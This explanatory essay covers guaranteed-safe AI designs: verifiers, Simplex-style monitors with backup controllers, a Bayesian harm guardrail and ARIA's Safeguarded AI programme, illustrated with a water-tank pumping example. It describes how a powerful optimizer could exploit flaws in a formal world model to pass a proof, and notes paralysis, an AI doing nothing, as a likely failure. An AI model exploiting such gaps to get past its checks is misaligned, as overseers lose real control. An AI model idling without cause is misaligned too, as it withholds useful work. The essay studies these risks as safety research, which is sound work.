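In guaranteed-safe AI proposals, a checker would work out what an AI system's output might do in the world and require a proof, or a calculated limit on the risk, before the output takes effect. This is more ambitious than most monitors for language-model agents, which compare a proposed tool call with a rule. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the intended targets as systems that may be too dangerous for people to interact with directly, but that can't yet discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. The monitor and the fallback in these designs both come from control engineering.

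### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe system as one that has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components:

- The **world model** describes how the system's surroundings respond to its outputs.
- The **safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The **verifier** checks that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

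Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap. The pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour. The world model might cap the town's use at 50 cubic metres an hour, and the specification might require that the tank not run dry in the next 24 hours. The verifier then has to show that the system's pumping plan keeps water in the tank for any pattern of use within that cap.

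This model leaves out when people take showers. Dalrymple and colleagues require such a model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible to include too much rather than too little. Ammann calls this a "sound overapproximation". The proof needs the claim "at most 50" to be true, but not precise. A shield's model has to be sound in the same sense.

Ammann distinguishes guarantees of different strength. The verifier might prove outright that two subsystems never run at the same time. It might prove that the probability of some failure is at most 1%. Or it might only produce an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing time. Such an estimate can be badly wrong at any given moment because the calculation may not yet have covered an important possibility.

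### A gatekeeper with a backup

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to build such systems. Its original plan, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, centres on a "gatekeeper" made largely from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems:

1. Some models help human experts write the world model and specification in a formal language that people can audit.
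2. Others search for a proof that a controller meets the specification. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the proof.
3. A training process turns a frontier model into a controller that is easy to verify.

The models that search for proofs don't have to be trustworthy, since a proof checker rejects faulty proofs. The world model and specification have no such check, so Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit them.

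Dalrymple makes the runtime safety layer part of the controller, asking for a "backup" policy that takes over when verification of the high-performance policy fails. The backup may perform worse, but it should satisfy the specification in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple suggests several ways to build such a system. One is to run a fast verifier during operation, for which the thesis cites the Black-Box Simplex design. This helps when proving every case in advance would take exponentially long. Another is probabilistic shielding during training, which keeps the policy from wasting time on actions the verifier would reject.

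For the water tank, the backup could run the pump continuously. The tank then gains at least 10 cubic metres an hour, so a monitor can use an ordinary Simplex rule that lets the AI system switch the pump off for an hour whenever the tank holds more than 50 cubic metres.

| Part | Simplex | Safeguarded AI as planned in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Any controller, unverified | A frontier model adapted to be easy to verify |
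| Model | Usually equations written by engineers | Formal model written with AI help and audited by people |
| Requirement | Stay where the fallback can recover | Keep the probability of harm below a limit for a set period |
| Check | Each action or plan, during operation | The whole controller in advance, each decision during operation, or both |
| Fallback | Simple controller, usually proved safe | Trained policy with stronger guarantees and lower performance |

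A guaranteed-safe AI design that runs its verifier live is nearly the same as Simplex. Proving a controller safe in advance removes the need to check each decision in a fraction of a second. But the proof covers only that controller, so engineers must repeat it whenever they retrain the controller, which they don't have to do with a Simplex monitor.

Dalrymple also wants a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model, to detect when the proof's assumptions no longer hold. If the tank's meters show the town using 70 cubic metres an hour, something is wrong with the model. Switching to the backup is still sensible, and may give someone enough time to find the burst pipe, but it no longer comes with a guarantee, because the backup's own proof assumed a limit of 50. Even with the pump running continuously, the tank now loses 10 cubic metres an hour. A backup only helps against errors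 in the model if its safety depends on fewer of the model's assumptions than the main controller's does.

### Whether these designs restrict the optimizer

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which influenced Dalrymple's plan, divides an AI system's work among separate roles, such as planning and evaluating plans. Drexler stresses that large, "arbitrarily-capable" models could fill any of these roles.

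Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published a first version of the plan in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It places one limit on the optimizer's objective, a time bound. Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that an agent's reward would turn negative if it kept working past its deadline instead of shutting down. A high-level policy might run for a week and the narrow agents under it for a minute. Kolly and Segerie list other bounds the plan would ideally include, such as confining an agent to one part of its environment or requiring several policies to agree before any action is taken, as with triplicated computers in aircraft.

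An agent limited to one minute may still search as hard as it can during that time. These measures are therefore more like a torque limit, which caps the force a motor can apply, than a quantilizer, which limits how strongly an agent optimizes.

Joe Collman, a critic in the forum discussions, asks whether a time-bounded goal also gives up any assurance about what happens after the deadline. A pumping plan proved safe for 24 hours might end with the tank nearly empty, just as a fire breaks out. The Simplex test addresses this by requiring the plan to end in a state from which the fallback can carry on, but this assurance extends only as far as the model describes what happens next.

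A comment under the 2022 post explores the question of strength further by restating a fragment of the plan with a deliberately odd task, which is to put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate and have no other large-scale effect. People build a detailed world model and treat it cautiously, as a set of models that should include one close to reality. An AI system searches for a policy together with a proof that, under every model in the set, the policy very probably does the task and nothing else. If a policy relies on a hidden trick, the hope is that at least one model in the set exposes it, so the proof fails. The set must not be so pessimistic that policies without such tricks fail too.

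The commenter thinks that finding such a policy may amount to building and aligning a very general AI in the first place. The commenter also argues that whatever can find the policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem", because a powerful search will find policies that satisfy the theorem's wording by exploiting a flaw in the models.

davidad has an answer to part of this. The plan uses checking algorithms in which AI supplies only the hints about where to look. Bad hints make the check slower but can't make it wrong. That protects the verifier from a devious optimizer. It does nothing about a set of models that leaves out the truth, and this is where the selection effect would do its damage.

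The same commenter also discusses soft optimization, and expects that if the approach works, there should be a toy example in which the only policies that pass are "doing some new breed of optimization" that is somehow milder. The commenter gives no such example, but reports that Dalrymple agreed one should be possible and had it on a list of things to demonstrate.

A rough example with the tank suggests some caution about the word "milder". Suppose one pumping plan saves £100 a day but works only if the town never uses more than 45 cubic metres an hour, while another saves £80 and works up to 50. A proof that covers every demand up to 50 rules out the first plan, so the resulting system is milder than one that relied on a best guess. But the search still picks the cheapest plan that passes, which will be one that runs the tank down as far as the proof allows. If the town ever uses 55, that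 plan will be among the first to fail. Requiring a proof under many models changes which policies survive but does not weaken the search among them, whereas a quantilizer weakens that search too.

Dalrymple's early plan, described in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, also involved discarding the AI modules that helped to write the world model, then training a new policy that would learn about the world only through that model. The policy could not deliberately aim for gaps between the model and reality, because it would have no information about them. It could still reach them by chance, or because the model overrates the actions there. The plan in the 2024 thesis loses some of this protection because it adapts a pretrained frontier model, which has learned a great deal about the real world from its training data.

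### A guardrail for uncertain models

The verifier's answer depends on the world model, and it may be unclear which of several models is true. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, worked on this problem with Michael Cohen and other colleagues in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their guardrail makes a cautious estimate of the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

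The guardrail starts with a list of theories about the world and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Its cautious estimate of an action's risk is the worst prediction among the theories that are still plausible. Averaging over all the theories, weighted by their current probabilities, would be simpler, but the average can understate a serious danger when the one theory that predicts disaster has a low weight.

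In a simplified form of the argument, a theory counts as plausible as long as its current probability is at least δ times its starting probability, where δ is a small number that the designer picks. If θ is a theory, D the data and a the action, the rule is:

block a if P(harm | a, θ) exceeds the limit for any θ with P(θ | D) ≥ δ · P(θ).

This works because data generated by the true theory rarely lower that theory's probability by much. The ratio of its starting probability to its current probability is at most 1 on average over the data it could generate. By a standard inequality, the probability that this ratio ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays on the plausible list, and the real risk of an action never exceeds the cautious estimate.

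Suppose the AI system wants to leave the pump off overnight, the limit on risk is 1%, and δ is 5%. Three theories describe the state of the pipes:

| Theory | Starting probability | Probability after meter readings | Plausible if at least | Risk that the tank runs dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 50% | 90% | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| Small leak | 30% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Burst main | 20% | 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

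The average risk is about 0.9%, so a guardrail that used the average would approve the action. The cautious guardrail drops the burst main from the list but keeps the small leak, estimates the risk at 4%, and blocks the action. There is a 90% chance that the pipes are sound, in which case the town has paid for electricity it didn't need. To get approval, the system has to wait for readings that bring the probability of a small leak below 1.5%.

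A 5% chance of losing the true theory is also far too high if the harm is a catastrophe. Lowering δ to 0.1% reduces the list's cut-off to 0.02%, which puts the burst main back on the list. The estimate then jumps to 100%, and the guardrail blocks the action whatever the limit. Stronger assurance therefore means more blocked actions, especially early on, before the data have ruled anything out. The extra blocking never ends if two theories predict the same data but disagree about the danger.

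The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start, with a probability above zero, and that the probabilities are calculated exactly. For any sizeable world model, they would have to be approximated, probably with neural networks, and an optimizer could then exploit errors in the approximation. Bengio and colleagues end with open problems that must be solved before their bounds can give a practical guardrail. The bound also applies to one action at a time, so small risks can add up, as they do with step-by-step shields. Like a shield, the guardrail leaves the agent free to take the best action that passes.

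davidad regards paralysis, an AI system that does nothing, as the most likely way for the open agency plan to fail. Some valuable tasks could probably escape it. The example given is robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly altering buildings, and that speak to people only from a tightly written script. As failures go, paralysis is a comparatively safe one, provided that doing nothing is itself harmless and that nobody responds to it by switching the guardrail off.

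### The argument over formal world models

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such guarantees will never be about the world itself, only about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could guarantee that its onboard program would run as designed, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the program. Dickson adds that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data about its starting state, and that it is hard to confirm that a real machine matches the one described in the proof.

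Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model only needs to be sound, not complete. For example, a system can establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without using the exact starting conditions. To verify the machine's identity, Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This is evidence that a crude model can produce a capable machine, but Ammann notes that the approximation had no proven limit on its error. A safety proof can't tolerate occasional failures the way a table-tennis robot can.

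In the other example, Dickson argues that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because predicting how dangerous a sequence is would require simulating a whole body. Ammann replies that to show a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check that no pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells would let it in. This calculation is much smaller, though still beyond current abilities, and it errs on the side of safety. It would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

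The water tank example involves the same tradeoff. The limit of 50 cubic metres an hour left out firefighting. Suppose hydrants can raise the total to 90 for up to three hours in a day. If a fire starts while the pump is off, the tank can lose 90 cubic metres in that hour and, with the backup running, 30 in each of the next two. The monitor must therefore keep more than 150 cubic metres in the tank before it allows the pump to stop, three times as much as before. Without a limit on how long a fire may last, no amount of water is enough and the proof is impossible. Somebody has to set the three-hour limit from experience of fires, because no verifier can supply it.

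Ammann's best reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit so that other people can inspect them. Dickson's point still holds in a narrower form, because "guaranteed" describes only the step from assumptions to conclusion. Engineers can test their assumptions about a tank or a power grid against decades of records, but no such records exist for an AI system with wide influence over people, and there is no obvious limit to the things that might matter.

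The two sides also disagree about specification. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's analogy that you can protect your hearing without understanding music, by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Collman doubts that safety in general has an equivalent to the volume limit. A limit on specified catastrophes still allows many undesirable futures, and a system that can help in ways nobody had considered can presumably do harm in such ways too. Dalrymple gave the whole open agency plan only about a 30% chance of working in time, so the dispute is mainly about whether such odds justify the effort.

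### The programme's change of course

The 2024 thesis had a political aim as well as a technical one. Dalrymple hoped to convince governments and companies that they could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees and still keep more than 5% of the economic value it would have without restrictions. They would also need to believe that in under 15 years they could reach the point where more powerful systems would be safe to release. If they believed both, cooperating would be in their own interest.

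In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning strand, which would have given £18 million to a single non-profit. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, says this was because frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the skills the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. Dalrymple had also come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

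In May 2026 Ammann, as programme director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million has gone into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann thinks timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and waterworks.

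Guaranteed-safe AI proposals still use the Simplex pattern, but in a smaller role. Ammann describes one possible application with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, plus a certificate for how the three behave together. Runtime monitoring of the model's assumptions serves as "defense-in-depth", one protection among several.

The pivot provides little evidence about whether a gatekeeper can work. No trial of one had failed. ARIA stopped paying for a component it expected to get for free, and it described its conviction in the vision as unchanged. The lower hopes for consensus are a judgement about politics and timing. However, the cancelled strand was meant to give direct evidence on the disputed point by showing, at least in simulation, that a learned controller with proven limits on its risk could outperform controllers without them.

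Cybersecurity will provide less evidence about formal world models. In a DARPA programme, formally verified components have already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But a firewall deals mostly with data packets in a known format, and even critics of formal world models tend to accept that software can be verified. Success would show that AI has made proofs easier to produce. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Dickson identified a similar difficulty in 2024.

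Published results are so far mainly theoretical. ARIA's page for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme names 22 theory projects but gives no findings for them. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the projects, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability proofs for the parts of a system into a proof about the whole. Neither the programme page nor the 2026 thesis reports a working gatekeeper. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
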